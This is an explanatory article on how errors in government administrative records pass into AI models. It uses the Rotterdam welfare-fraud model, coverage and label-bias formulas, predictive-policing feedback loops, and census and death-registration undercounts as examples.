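# Risks of training AI on state-curated administrative datasets

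## Administrative records and how they reach AI models

Public bodies keep records to do their work. Tax offices record what people earn, schools record who attends, and benefits offices record whom they pay and whether the payments were correct. Statisticians have reused such records for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now also use them to train models that predict what a person will do and to supply language models with facts about a country. Before the records reach a developer, officials usually select, correct and recode them, and decide who may have them. Gaps and errors in the records, and any changes officials make, can affect a model whose users never see the original files.

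### One investigation in Rotterdam

The Dutch city of Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and checks every year whether some of them are still eligible. From 2017 to 2021, it used a machine-learning model to help choose whom to check. Reporters at WIRED and Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years obtaining the model, its code and the data behind it, and published the results in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). Rotterdam was the only one of the dozens of cities they approached that gave them this much material, so its files offer an unusually clear view of how a person's case becomes a row in a table.

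The city investigated some recipients at random and others after anonymous tips. It also ran themed checks, for example on single men in one neighbourhood. Once the model was running, its scores accounted for up to a third of each year's investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023). Only recipients who were investigated can appear in the training data, because the others have no recorded outcome.

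Caseworkers also enter a lot of information about each person, including facts such as age or the number of days at the current address. But 54 of the model's 315 variables came from caseworkers' subjective assessments, such as how well the person can persuade others. There is also a field for general comments, where a caseworker might write that a client is making no effort. The manual for caseworkers did not mention that a risk model would use their notes.

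Investigators then ask for bank statements and proof of address, and sometimes visit the home. One woman had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday, though investigators found no wrongdoing. Recipients break the law if they do not immediately report even small changes in their finances or living situation. The city itself says that many violations stem from this law and its reporting procedure, which many recipients do not understand. The training data nevertheless labeled cases only "yes fraud" or "no fraud", so a forgotten form received the same label as a deliberate scheme.

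The outcome is also not always final. The city pursued one man for fraud in 2018, and he cleared his name in June 2021 after two appeals. Any training table that included his case in the meantime would have contained a result that a court later overturned.

Software developers made the last set of decisions. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version of the model, and the city took over its development in 2018. The developers reduced the comment field to a 1 if the caseworker had written anything and a 0 if not, so praise and criticism were both recorded as 1. They split the district of residence into nine yes-or-no columns. Another column recorded the person's language as one of 265 numerical codes; about half the people had the code 0, and the city told the reporters that it did not know what 0 meant. The finished table described 12,707 past investigations. The city's audit office,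 Rekenkamer Rotterdam, examined the model in 2021 and could not trace which choices officials had made on ethical questions, according to its report *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology").

### What the model learns from the table

The *label* is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, here "yes fraud" or "no fraud". A *feature* is any recorded characteristic the model uses to predict it. During training, Rotterdam's software built 500 decision trees, each correcting for the mistakes of the earlier ones. Each tree was a chain of up to nine questions about features, such as "Is your gender female?" The trees' combined answers gave each recipient a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked recipients by score, and those in the top tenth risked an investigation.

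This model predicts whether an investigation of the kind Rotterdam used to carry out would have ended with a recorded violation, which is not the same as predicting fraud. Its predictions may match actual fraud closely or poorly, and the table alone is not enough to determine which.

A *proxy* is a feature that stands in for something else, often something the developers left out on purpose. Rotterdam's table had no column for ethnicity, but it had about 20 on language, including whether the person had met the Dutch-language requirement for welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports considered these the strongest proxy for ethnicity in the data, and Rekenkamer Rotterdam raised the same concern about low literacy. The city eventually agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also read poorly.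 That objection is fair, but even a loose correlation is enough for a model to treat two groups differently.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later applied to. About half of the people in Rotterdam's training data had the label "yes fraud", but investigators found violations by only about 21 percent of the recipients the city had chosen at random. If the two groups differed only in this rate, a score of 0.5 would correspond to about a 0.21 chance of a violation.

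Inflation of that kind does little harm to a ranking, because everyone's score rises together and the order stays the same, but it matters a great deal when there is a fixed cutoff. Amsterdam, which tested a similar model in 2023, sent every application with a score above 0.56 for further investigation. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of the model's training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while the city's staff had been flagging around 7 percent of recipients. The groups also differ in more than the rate, since people who are reported by their neighbours are presumably not a random sample of everyone on welfare.

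### Records, registers and surveys

*Administrative data* are records made to run a public service or enforce a rule, not to answer a research question. Statisticians sometimes use the term more widely. *Using Administrative and Secondary Sources for Official Statistics* (2011), a handbook from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, includes private holdings such as credit records, on the ground that governments keep handing public functions to private firms. The handbook also repeats two points from a 1987 account by Gordon Brackstone of Statistics Canada that fit Rotterdam closely. The agency that administers the service controls how the data are produced. The purpose of the record may also affect how the agency treats the person in it, which gives that person, and sometimes the agency, a reason to care what it contains.

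A *register* is a continuously updated list of all units of one kind, such as residents or firms, kept by an authority. It needs a way to tell units apart, preferably an identification number, so that officials can update the right entry when someone moves or a firm closes. The United Nations Statistics Division's *Handbook on Registers-Based Population and Housing Censuses* (2022) distinguishes administrative registers, which agencies keep for their own work, from statistical registers, which statisticians build from them using their own definitions. Rotterdam's roll of welfare recipients is a register. Its investigation files are administrative data but not a register, because they cover only the recipients someone chose to investigate.

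In a *survey*, by contrast, researchers decide what they want to know, then write the questions and choose whom to ask. They control the definitions and usually know how they drew the sample. But surveys are expensive, people refuse to answer, and very few respondents come from small groups. *Official statistics* are the figures that a government's statistical bodies publish about the country's people and economy. They can be based on surveys, administrative data or both.

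Much of the appeal of administrative records is their low cost. Finland drew its 2000 census entirely from administrative sources and spent about €0.20 per inhabitant. The United Kingdom, which used paper questionnaires, spent €6.20, and Switzerland spent €13.60. UNECE calls this gap perhaps the strongest argument for using administrative data, though it adds that setting up such a system can cost as much as setting up a survey. Using records also lets Finland produce census figures every year, while countries with traditional methods produce them every five or ten years.

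For machine learning, the number of people the records cover and the years they span may matter even more than their price. Sweden's registers cover its whole population over several decades, which gives a developer millions of examples and lets a model connect what happened to a person at 20 with what happened at 35. UNECE notes that administrative sources often cover all, or almost all, of their target population. However, the target population includes only the people the rule or service concerns. A complete list of welfare recipients, for example, would still miss any people in need who never apply.

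### State curation

Records seldom go straight from the office that made them to an AI developer. *State curation* is the set of choices a public body makes when it selects, cleans, recodes, links, aggregates, withholds and publishes data. Agencies do not always take these steps in the same order, and some skip a few.

The first step is usually to select which files, years and columns to use. Rotterdam changed its choice of variables four times before it gave up the model. Cleaning means deciding which entries cannot be right. If one field lists a person as childless and another lists two children, someone has to choose which field to believe. Lighthouse Reports counted more than 130 such dependencies between fields in Rotterdam's data. Recoding replaces one set of values with another, as with the comments that became ones and zeros.

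Linking joins records about the same person from different sources. The Nordic countries do this for their censuses, joining population, tax, education and other registers. Without a shared identification number, statisticians have to match records on details such as name, sex, address and date of birth, and a misspelt name may leave part of someone's history out of the linked record.

Aggregation turns individual records into totals and averages. The UK Government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026) recommends that departments keep three layers of each dataset: the raw records ("bronze"), a cleaned version ("silver") and an aggregated one ("gold"). The gold layer suits dashboards but is generally unsuitable for training, because aggregation removes the detail and variation that a model learns from. Aggregates are the safest layer to publish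 because they reveal the least about individuals. However, when a department releases only totals to protect privacy, outsiders cannot train much on its data.

Withholding administrative data makes models harder to check as well as to train. Rotterdam cited privacy when it refused to give reporters its training data, and sent charts of each variable instead. The file with the charts accidentally included the individual rows, but the reporters never received the labels, so they could work out which groups scored high but not whether the model was wrong more often about one group than another.

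Putting files on a website is only one way governments supply data to AI developers. *The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Adams, Adeleke and colleagues for the Global Partnership on AI, an international expert body, lists contracts, open data, data stewardship and public-private partnerships. Its cases differ widely in who decides on access. Under a 2015 agreement, Britain's National Health Service gave the AI company DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients for an app to speed up the diagnosis of kidney injuries; the public learned of it later and objected. In Taiwan, the government only vets the companies, and people choose through an app which of them may see their health records. Governments also increasingly release data through a *government data platform*, a state-run service where users find, obtain or analyse the data of many public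 bodies, as in the United Kingdom, India and China.

### Four routes into AI

Rotterdam took the oldest of the four routes. Developers arrange records in a table, with one row per person or case, and train a model to predict the label from the features. Such models can be small. Amsterdam's used 15 features, none of which was gender or ethnic background, and its designers chose a type of algorithm because people can inspect how it reaches a score. The label, "investigation worthy", was weaker because, as the city admitted, staff could interpret it in different ways.

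A newer approach trains models on whole life histories. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (Stark, Sopasakis and colleagues, 2025) turned the yearly records of 6.9 million people from 2001 to 2013 into prose. Software replaced each numerical code with its official description from that year's code list and put the descriptions into sentences. One person's text might describe a financial assistant in accounting and bookkeeping who moves from Halmstad to Göteborg in 2006. The study then took language models that other developers had trained on ordinary text and adapted them to predict from each biography whether the person would move to another municipality between 2013 and 2017. An earlier Danish model also treated lives as sequences of events, but represented the events with artificial symbols.

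In the Swedish case the label comes from the register too. A "move" is a change in the recorded municipality, so a student who leaves home without telling the authorities is labelled as not having moved. The researchers kept only people who were in the registers before 2010 and still there in 2015, which excludes anyone who died or emigrated in between. Statistics Sweden supplied the data under a restricted licence, and others can see the code and some synthetic examples but none of the real records.

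The third route is *pretraining*, the first and largest stage in building a language model, when the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. That collection can include laws, ministry websites, statistical releases and published tables. Nobody labels each case, because the next word serves as the target. Individual records rarely reach the model this way, but totals do. The caseworker's remark from Rotterdam would stay in the file, while the statement that the city imposed 2,400 benefit penalties in 2019 could reach the model from any report or news article that repeats it. Those sources may well omit the footnote explaining what counts as a penalty.

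In *retrieval*, software searches a government source for material relevant to a user's question, and the language model uses that material to write its answer. The data never enter the model's parameters. The UK Government advises departments to prepare documents for retrieval by splitting them into passages and storing each passage as a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that software can find passages close in meaning to the question. For structured data, it points to the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets data providers describe their holdings in machine-readable form and AI systems request data from them. The aggregated gold layer is a poor basis for training but may be sufficient for retrieval.

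Mistakes are easier to correct by some routes than by others. When an agency corrects a figure in a source that an AI system searches, the system can use the new figure in its next answer. Correcting a record that was used as training data doesn't change the model until someone learns that the wrong version was included and retrains the model.

### Three faults in the records

Three kinds of fault matter for all four routes. Coverage gaps occur when records leave out people or events they should cover, such as a violation by someone whom nobody investigated. Misreporting occurs when a recorded value is false because someone benefits from it, as when a recipient conceals income or an office misstates the numbers its superiors judge it by to look better. Category change occurs when the definition, code list or recording practice behind a variable changes but the variable keeps its name or use.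 For example, Rotterdam has since relaxed its rules on how much money recipients may accept from friends and family, so a gift that made someone a "yes fraud" in an older file might not count as a violation today.

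## How errors in records pass into a trained model

Statisticians have a fairly complete list of what can go wrong with administrative records. In *Topics of statistical theory for register-based statistics* (2011), Li-Chun Zhang adapted a *total-error framework* from survey research to registers. Such a framework is meant to cover every point at which data can come to differ from what someone wanted to measure.

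Zhang distinguishes errors of *representation* (which people or events are in the data) from errors of *measurement* (what is recorded about them). Both can arise when an agency creates its own file (phase one) and when someone combines that file with others (phase two).

Zhang's main example is a register of jobs that a government keeps to administer sick pay and child-care benefits. Some jobs never enter it because the rules exempt them. If employers must report only jobs that last more than two weeks at 20 or more hours a week, a nine-day job stays out even if it involved over 40 hours of work. Other jobs are missing because an employer forgot to report them. Measurement errors can arise when an employer enters the wrong date, or when an official introduces a new mistake while correcting an old one. In phase two, statisticians may link a job to the wrong person. They may also group people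 into households that do not exist, because they often have to piece households together from addresses and family ties.

A missing record can also turn into a wrong label. Suppose a worker loses a job and the employer does not report it, so the event is missing from the list of events. When a statistician rearranges that list into a table with one row per person, the worker still has a row but is wrongly counted as employed. If a developer uses employment as the label, the model is trained on that error. Zhang found that corrections to the job register can keep arriving for many years, so the labels also depend on the day the developer copied the file.

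Blackwell and Rogers (2021), in *Longitudinal linkage of administrative data; design principles and the total error framework*, extended Zhang's scheme to data that follow people over time. They warn that duplicate records can mask missing people. If a register omits 50,000 residents and lists another 50,000 twice, its total is correct, but a model trained on it gets no records for the first group and double records for the second.

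### When people are missing

*Coverage error* includes both coverage gaps and people who are listed but should not be. An agency once asked the statistician Xiao-Li Meng whether to trust a 5 percent survey sample or an administrative dataset covering 80 percent of the population. The answer depends on who is missing, and *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives an exact formula for the resulting error.

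Let G be the outcome, equal to 1 for people to whom it happened and 0 for everyone else. Let R be 1 for people in the records and 0 for people outside them, and let f be the share of the population in the records. The average outcome in the records is the population average of R × G, divided by f. Subtracting the true average of G leaves

error = covariance of R and G ÷ f

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so the formula becomes

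error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between being in the records and having the outcome, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The formula holds however people got into the records.

A country of 10 million people might have records that cover 9 million. If 9.5 percent of the people in the records and 14.5 percent of those outside them have a certain illness, the true rate is 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 14.5 = 10 percent, and the records understate it by half a percentage point. In Meng's terms, √(0.1 / 0.9) is one third and σ is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so ρ is −0.05, a correlation most researchers would dismiss as tiny.

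A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ / √n. Setting 0.3 / √n equal to 0.005 gives n = 3,600, so the nine million records estimate this average about as accurately as a random sample of 3,600 people. A researcher who treated the records as a random sample would conclude, with great confidence, that the rate lies between 9.48 and 9.52 percent. Meng warns that more data makes researchers who do this more certain of a wrong answer.

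In a country of 100 million people with the same percentages, 90 million records would still be only about as accurate as a random sample of 3,600. Recording more of the missing people would improve accuracy a great deal. If the records covered 99 percent of the original 10 million people and the gap between recorded and unrecorded people stayed the same, the error would fall to 0.05 points, and the records would be as accurate as a random sample of more than 300,000.

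The formula has two limits. Nobody can calculate ρ from the records alone, because everyone in them has R = 1. The formula also assumes that every recorded value is correct. *Big data, big problems* (2021) objected, in a dispute over two large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, that the measure leaves out every survey error except sampling bias. Meng also states that the values must be correct, a condition that is hard for administrative data to meet.

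In effect, a model estimates a separate rate for each combination of features, and the formula applies within each combination. Suppose the missing people are mostly young. If the young people in the records resemble those outside them, a model that uses age can still learn the right rate for the young. But if the missing people are sicker than others of the same age and nothing else in the table reflects this, the model will underestimate their risk.

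This may be why deleting people from training data sometimes does surprisingly little harm. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed some or all members of a disadvantaged group from the training data but kept them in the test data. This led to less discrimination than falsifying the group's labels did. However, the researchers removed people by group, not by outcome, so the members who remained were still typical of their group. Meng's worst cases arise when the outcome affects who is missing.

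### When the record misses what happened

A person can also be in the records with the wrong outcome. Call the share of true cases that officials record the *detection rate*. Then

recorded rate = true rate × detection rate + false records

where "false records" means the share of all people whom officials wrongly record as cases. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a general version in which the error rates can differ from person to person.

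In a hypothetical case, 10 percent of benefit recipients break a rule in each of two districts, North and South. Officials detect 80 percent of violations in North and 40 percent in South, and never accuse anyone falsely. The records therefore show a violation rate of 8 percent in North and 4 percent in South. A model trained on them will rate people in North as twice as risky as people in South, although the true risk is the same. The records have *label bias*, a systematic gap between the recorded outcome and the outcome of interest.

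Developers normally test a model on records they held back from training. That does not help here, because the same officials made those records too:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 10% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 40% |
| Recorded rate, in training and test data | 8% | 4% |
| Prediction of the trained model | 8% | 4% |
| Its apparent error in the test | none | none |
| Apparent error of a model that predicts the true rate | 2 points too high | 6 points too high |

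When the test records contain the same errors as the training records, a model that reproduces those errors gets a perfect result, while a model that predicted the true values would fail. A larger test set with the same errors would only make the developer more confident in choosing the biased model.

Fairness checks can also mislead when they rely on faulty labels, a problem that *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls the "biased ruler effect". The study tested models that outline objects in pictures, and it could compare corrupted labels with clean ones, which agencies rarely have. In one test with enlarged outlines in the labels, the accuracy gap between groups appeared about five times its true size when measured against the corrupted labels. Shrinking the outlines made the gap look smaller than it was. A developer who adjusted the model until the measured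 gap closed could therefore widen the real one.

More detailed records can make a model worse at predicting offending. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, consider models that predict arrests because nobody can observe all offending. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there detect a larger share of offences, so that person has probably committed fewer. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future. But a model that uses neighbourhood as an input will give that person the higher score, because an arrest is more likely there.

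In a simulation of this situation, adding the neighbourhood always improved predictions of arrest, but it worsened predictions of offending whenever the neighbourhood had only a weak effect on behaviour. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove a rule for when to leave a feature out, at least where predictions are linear in that feature. Under this rule, developers should drop a feature if, among people who are otherwise alike, it rises with the recorded outcome and falls with the true one, or the reverse. Checking this requires some knowledge of the true outcome, or at least a defensible guess.

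### When the ranking survives

If scores are too high or too low by the same proportion for everyone, the ranking stays the same. When detection rates differ, the model ranks a riskier area with less detection correctly only if its true risk is high enough to outweigh the lower detection rate. If 80 percent of violations are detected in North and 40 percent in South, and North's true violation rate is 10 percent, South's true rate would have to exceed 20 percent before the model ranked it as riskier. At 15 percent, South would still look safer, with a recorded rate of 6 percent against North's 8.

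Menon and colleagues give broader conditions under which noisy labels still rank people correctly by risk. The chance of an error must depend only on a person's true risk and be highest for borderline cases. The chance of missing a true case, minus the chance of recording a false one, must also not rise with risk. These conditions suit handwritten digits when a labeler mostly gets the illegible ones wrong, but they fit administrative records poorly because a violation may go unnoticed for reasons unrelated to the person's risk, such as an understaffed local office.

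They also prove that a model that learns the recorded rates will still put everyone on the correct side of a 50 percent cutoff if, for any given kind of person, officials are as likely to miss a true case as to record a false one. This holds even if error rates differ between kinds of people. The result does not extend to other cutoffs or to North and South, where officials miss many cases but record no false ones.

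### One variable, two meanings

A change in a label's definition can mislead a model even when every violation is detected. Suppose a benefits office counts both hidden jobs and unreported gifts as violations. Every year 10 percent of recipients hide a job and another 5 percent fail to report a gift, so the recorded rate is 15 percent. If the office then stops counting gifts, the rate drops to 10 percent, although nobody has changed their behaviour. A model that uses the year as a feature learns that violations are falling, and it may project the fall into later years.

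Leaving out the year causes a different mistake. Suppose all the unreported gifts go to the fifth of recipients who get regular bank transfers from relatives. Under the old rule, 35 percent of these recipients have a violation, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. Under the new rule, the rate is 10 percent in both groups. A model trained on equal numbers of old and new cases estimates a rate of 22.5 percent for people with transfers. It adds 12.5 points to their risk because of the transfers, which no longer predict violations.

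A test on a mixture of old and new records would again count the mistake as correct, but a test on only the newest records would expose it. Category change can therefore leave evidence that unequal detection does not. A sudden drop might reflect a new rule, a new computer system or a real improvement, so someone has to know that the rule changed to interpret the drop correctly. Blackwell and Rogers list policy, technology, politics and even ecological events among the things that can affect records over time.

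Officials can try to join the two periods with a *crosswalk*, a table that translates the codes of one classification into those of another. This works well only if each old code has one clear counterpart. In Zhang's example, a senior researcher might be a professor at one institute and an assistant professor at another. Whichever code the crosswalk assigns, some people will end up in the wrong category.

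### When predictions decide where officials look

Once an agency uses a model, the model's predictions can affect which records officials make next. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues study this effect in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) using an urn model, a standard tool in probability theory.

One police officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn contains red balls for recorded crimes in A and black balls for recorded crimes in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching area. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. The officer finds crime at exactly the true rate in whichever area they visit, which is a generous assumption about the police.

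Suppose the two areas have equal crime rates, but the urn starts with 90 red balls for area A and 10 black balls for the other area. The officer visits A nine days out of ten and finds about nine times as much crime there. New balls are therefore added in about the same proportion as the old ones, and the urn does not tend towards an even split. Ensign and colleagues show that the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and not on crime. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely.

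Even a slight difference in crime rates makes the result more extreme. If the rate is 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, the officer eventually visits only B, with probability 1. Dividing visits in proportion to crime would send the officer to B about 52 percent of the time. This happens because a visit to B is slightly more likely to add a ball than a visit to A, and each ball added for B makes another visit there more likely.

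This result concerns the very long run. In the urn's average behaviour, the number of B's balls grows roughly as the number of A's balls to the power 1.1. Starting from an even split, B would have twice as many balls as A only after A's count had grown about a thousandfold. A larger difference in crime rates and letting old records expire both speed this up. In simulations with Oakland drug-crime data that had a larger difference and let old records expire, the urns approached the limit within 1,000 days.

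Crimes that residents report make the loop much weaker when they account for many of the records, because they are recorded no matter where the officer goes. If these reports get half the weight in the 10-and-11-percent example, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives A about 46 percent of visits, close to its proportional share of 48. With rates of 10 and 20 percent, A gets about 27 percent, compared with a proportional share of 33. The formula assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate.

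Ensign and colleagues also propose a remedy, discounting each record by how likely the officer was to be there. If the officer spends 90 percent of days in A, the model should keep only a tenth of the crimes the officer finds there and nine tenths of those from B. The urn then settles at the true ratio. An agency can do this only if it knows how likely each visit was, and they warn that the fix may fail when discovered or reported crime does not track the true rate. In North and South, for example, equal numbers of visits would still produce unequal records.

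### Why more data does not fix it

*Random error* is unrelated to who people are or what happened to them. If a clerk mistypes one label in twenty, the recorded differences between groups shrink, but no group benefits from the mistakes. A developer can usually recover most of the lost accuracy by adding more cases. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that adding features generally helps when the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by independent noise. *Systematic error* shifts the records of particular people in a particular direction. Quadrupling the number of records halves the typical random error in an average but does not change the systematic error.

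In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) estimated how much more remote jobs paid in 35,618 LinkedIn postings, using a language model's labels to identify which jobs were remote. The model almost never flagged a job wrongly, so it would have passed the usual check, in which someone reads a sample of the flagged cases. But it missed 55 percent of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8 percent more than the ones it found. The estimated pay gap was nearly 40 percent too low.

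Farahat then kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, which removed about two thirds of the bias. Most of the bias therefore came from which jobs the model missed. The remaining third shows that random errors in a feature also cause bias, because they mix the groups together and shrink the apparent difference between them. Adding more cases does not correct this. Ten times as many postings would make Farahat's original estimate look about three times as precise but leave it just as biased.

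### What outside information can reveal

Closer analysis of the same records has limited value. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a way to find areas whose crime records look unusual compared with those of similar areas. An unusual pattern could mean that residents report less crime, that police work differently or that less crime occurs, and it is impossible to tell which from the records alone.

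An *independent measure* is a survey, sensor or inspection that measures the same quantity without relying on the record under test. For coverage, one reliable figure for the whole population is enough to calculate Meng's ρ. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) does this for vaccination surveys, and notes that errors in the benchmark affect the result. A benchmark survey also needs a fairly large sample. In the country of 10 million, a random survey of 14,400 people would have a typical error of a quarter of a percentage point, which is barely small enough to detect the half-point error in the records.

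Correcting errors in labels requires checking people whom the records do not flag. Thorough checks of 1,000 randomly chosen recipients in each of the two districts would find about 100 violations per district, where the files show 80 in North and 40 in South. The agency could then estimate the detection rates and divide the recorded violation rates by them, which gives 10 percent in both districts (8 / 0.8 and 4 / 0.4). Farahat recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged cases and hiding the outcome under study from the people who check them. Rotterdam's random investigations are a useful start because they include people who were not flagged, but an investigator who is stricter with some recipients would bias the random sample too.

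Sometimes a developer can replace the label. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compares models trained on recorded diagnoses with models trained on blood tests. Each model chose a tenth of the participants for testing. Among non-white participants with undiagnosed diabetes, the model trained on diagnoses selected 32 percent, and the model trained on blood tests selected 89 percent. The figure for white participants did not change. The improvement came from testing far more of the non-white participants without a diagnosis, 74 percent instead of 26 percent. Under either model, about 3 percent of the tests in that group found diabetes, only slightly more than the 2.6 percent expected from testing everyone in it. Replacing the label therefore directed more testing to the group the diagnoses had missed, but did little to identify which of its members had diabetes.

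Where nobody can observe the truth, researchers have to rely on indirect clues. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) summarises work by Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, who use duplicate complaints to city governments to estimate how often residents report problems. If several residents report the same fallen tree within hours, people in that area probably report most fallen trees. If a second report takes weeks, many other fallen trees there have probably gone unreported. The method needs problems that several people can notice, so it would not work for a private matter such as undeclared income.

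Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, use sensor readings and other measurements that reflect the true outcome but come from outside the reporting process. Their software first estimates an event's severity from these measurements, then attributes whatever remains unexplained in the official figure to reporting bias. The method requires measurements free of that bias, and comparable events with and without it. It worked in simulations where the researchers knew the answer. They also applied it to official records of disaster losses, but had no true losses to check the result against.

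## Who and what government records leave out

The US Census Bureau tried to count everyone living in the United States on 1 April 2020. A census is the closest thing many governments have to a full list of the population, and officials use it to check other records. It isn't administrative data, because its purpose is to count people rather than to serve them. After the count, the bureau ran a separate survey to find out whom it had missed.

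### People the census missed

In this Post-Enumeration Survey, interviewers list the people living at a sample of addresses, and statisticians look for the same people in the census. Suppose the census correctly lists 900 residents of a district, and the interviewers find 500 residents, 450 of whom are also in the census. The census counted 90 percent of the people the interviewers found. If it counted the same share of everyone else, the district has 900 / 0.9 = 1,000 residents, and the census missed 100 of them.

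The national total was very accurate. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022) puts the net undercount at 0.24 percent, or 782,000 people, which is not statistically different from zero. The results for particular groups were much worse:

| Group | Net error, 2010 | Net error, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | −4.88% | −5.64% |
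| Hispanic people | −1.54% | −4.99% |
| Black people | −2.06% | −3.30% |
| Children under 5 | −0.72% | −2.79% |
| Non-Hispanic white people | +0.83% | +1.64% |
| Asian people | 0.00% | +2.62% |

The increases for Black people and for American Indians on reservations could be due to chance, but the increase for Hispanic people is too large to be. The census also missed renters and overcounted homeowners, partly because people with holiday homes are sometimes counted at both addresses, as the Los Angeles Times' *Latinos undercounted by 5% in latest census* (2022) explained. Most of these patterns are old. The Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census* lists Black and Hispanic people, young children and renters among the groups that the census has persistently undercounted since 1990.

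The census total was nearly right because large errors offset each other. The survey estimated that the census failed to count 18.8 million people correctly. But the census also contained about 7 million records that should not have been there, mostly duplicates, and about 11 million records for people whose details the bureau filled in statistically.

A developer can introduce these errors without using census records directly. If a hospital system records every case of an illness among Hispanic residents and the developer divides by the census count, the illness rate will be about 5 percent too high.

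### Births and deaths that nobody registers

In many countries the gaps are far larger. About 77 percent of the world's children under five have a registered birth, according to Get in the Picture's *New global data on birth registration* (2024), which summarises a UNICEF report. Around 150 million do not, more than half of them in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Africanews' *UNICEF says birth registration improving but millions of children remain invisible* (2024).

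These figures come largely from household surveys, which Our World in Data (2026) describes as the only source in most low- and middle-income countries. The surveys usually measure the share of children under five whose births are registered, while figures from registers usually measure the share of births that officials registered, often within a set time. A child whose parents register the birth after four years counts as registered in the survey but is missing from the register for those four years. A developer who copies last year's births from the register may therefore miss more children than the survey figure suggests.

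Death records are even less complete. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 61 million people died in 2023. According to WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026), countries reported a cause for only about 21 million of these deaths, and the cause was specific enough to be useful for about 12 million. WHO's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026) states that nearly a third of countries have never reported causes of death. A model trained on the 12 million usable records would learn mostly from countries with good registers. It may work elsewhere if people there die of similar causes, but this is hard to check without the missing records.

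Death registration can vary widely between neighbouring countries. The Pacific Community's *Four in five Pacific deaths still go unregistered* (2026) reports that eight Pacific countries register every death and Samoa registers 92 percent, while the Solomon Islands register 39 percent, Tuvalu 13 percent and Papua New Guinea 2 percent. The regional average is just under 20 percent, presumably because most of the region's people live in Papua New Guinea.

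Coverage can also change within a few years. From 2020 to 2023, countries reported 7.0 million deaths from COVID-19, but WHO estimates that 22.1 million more people died than earlier trends would have predicted. For every reported death, there was nearly one additional death beyond those reported in 2020 and about nine by 2023, an increase WHO attributes largely to a decline in testing. Some of the additional deaths had other causes, such as disrupted health care, so the comparison does not precisely measure unreported infections. Still, a model trained on the reported deaths would have learned that the pandemic faded faster than it did.

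### Crimes that never reach the police

Police files usually begin with a call from a victim, so they leave out many crimes that victims don't report. The US government's National Crime Victimization Survey asks a large random sample of households what crimes they experienced and whether anyone told the police. In 2023, victims said the police knew of about 45 percent of violent crimes and 30 percent of property crimes.

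Police files distort the mix of crimes because victims report some kinds more often than others. Most people report a stolen car, partly because insurers want a police report, but most don't report other thefts. If victims reported three quarters of car thefts and one quarter of other thefts, the ratio of car thefts to other thefts would be three times as high in police files as in reality. A model trained on those files to assign patrols would favor areas where more people own insured cars.

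A crime that a victim reports may still go unrecorded, because an officer has to write the record. The survey also provides little information about drug offences, which usually have no victim to interview.

### People who leave few records

Government records can contain much more information about some people in a register than about others. People who use public clinics, live in public housing and receive benefits generate a record nearly every time they deal with these services, while people who pay private doctors and landlords generate few records that the government can use.

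Suppose a fifth of parents at every income level have a drinking problem and all of them get treatment. If 90 percent of the poorer parents and 10 percent of the richer parents use public clinics, the government's records will show a problem for 18 percent of poorer parents and 2 percent of richer ones. A model that uses treatment as a warning sign will then rate the poorer parents as more dangerous. Critics have raised this concern about child welfare models built on service records. Better record-keeping at the clinics would not help, because their records are already correct.

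Gaps in government records can hurt people by making them appear to need less help than they do. A model that predicts who will need medical care may give a low score to someone with no recorded visits. The data would show zero visits whether that person is healthy, sees a private doctor or is too afraid of the authorities to seek care.

### Records that fail to match

Information can also get lost when officials link files. The software may fail to connect two records of the same person, or it may join records of different people.

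The US Census Bureau has tested how well linked records could replace a census. *Noncitizen Coverage and Its Effects on U.S. Population Statistics* (2023) combined 31 types of administrative and commercial records and estimated a population 3.0 percent larger than the 2020 census count. In these records, 19.8 percent of noncitizens had an address that the researchers could not link to any address the census had used, compared with 5.7 percent of citizens. At these rates, if a developer kept only people with linked addresses, a file that was 10 percent noncitizens would become about 8.6 percent noncitizens.

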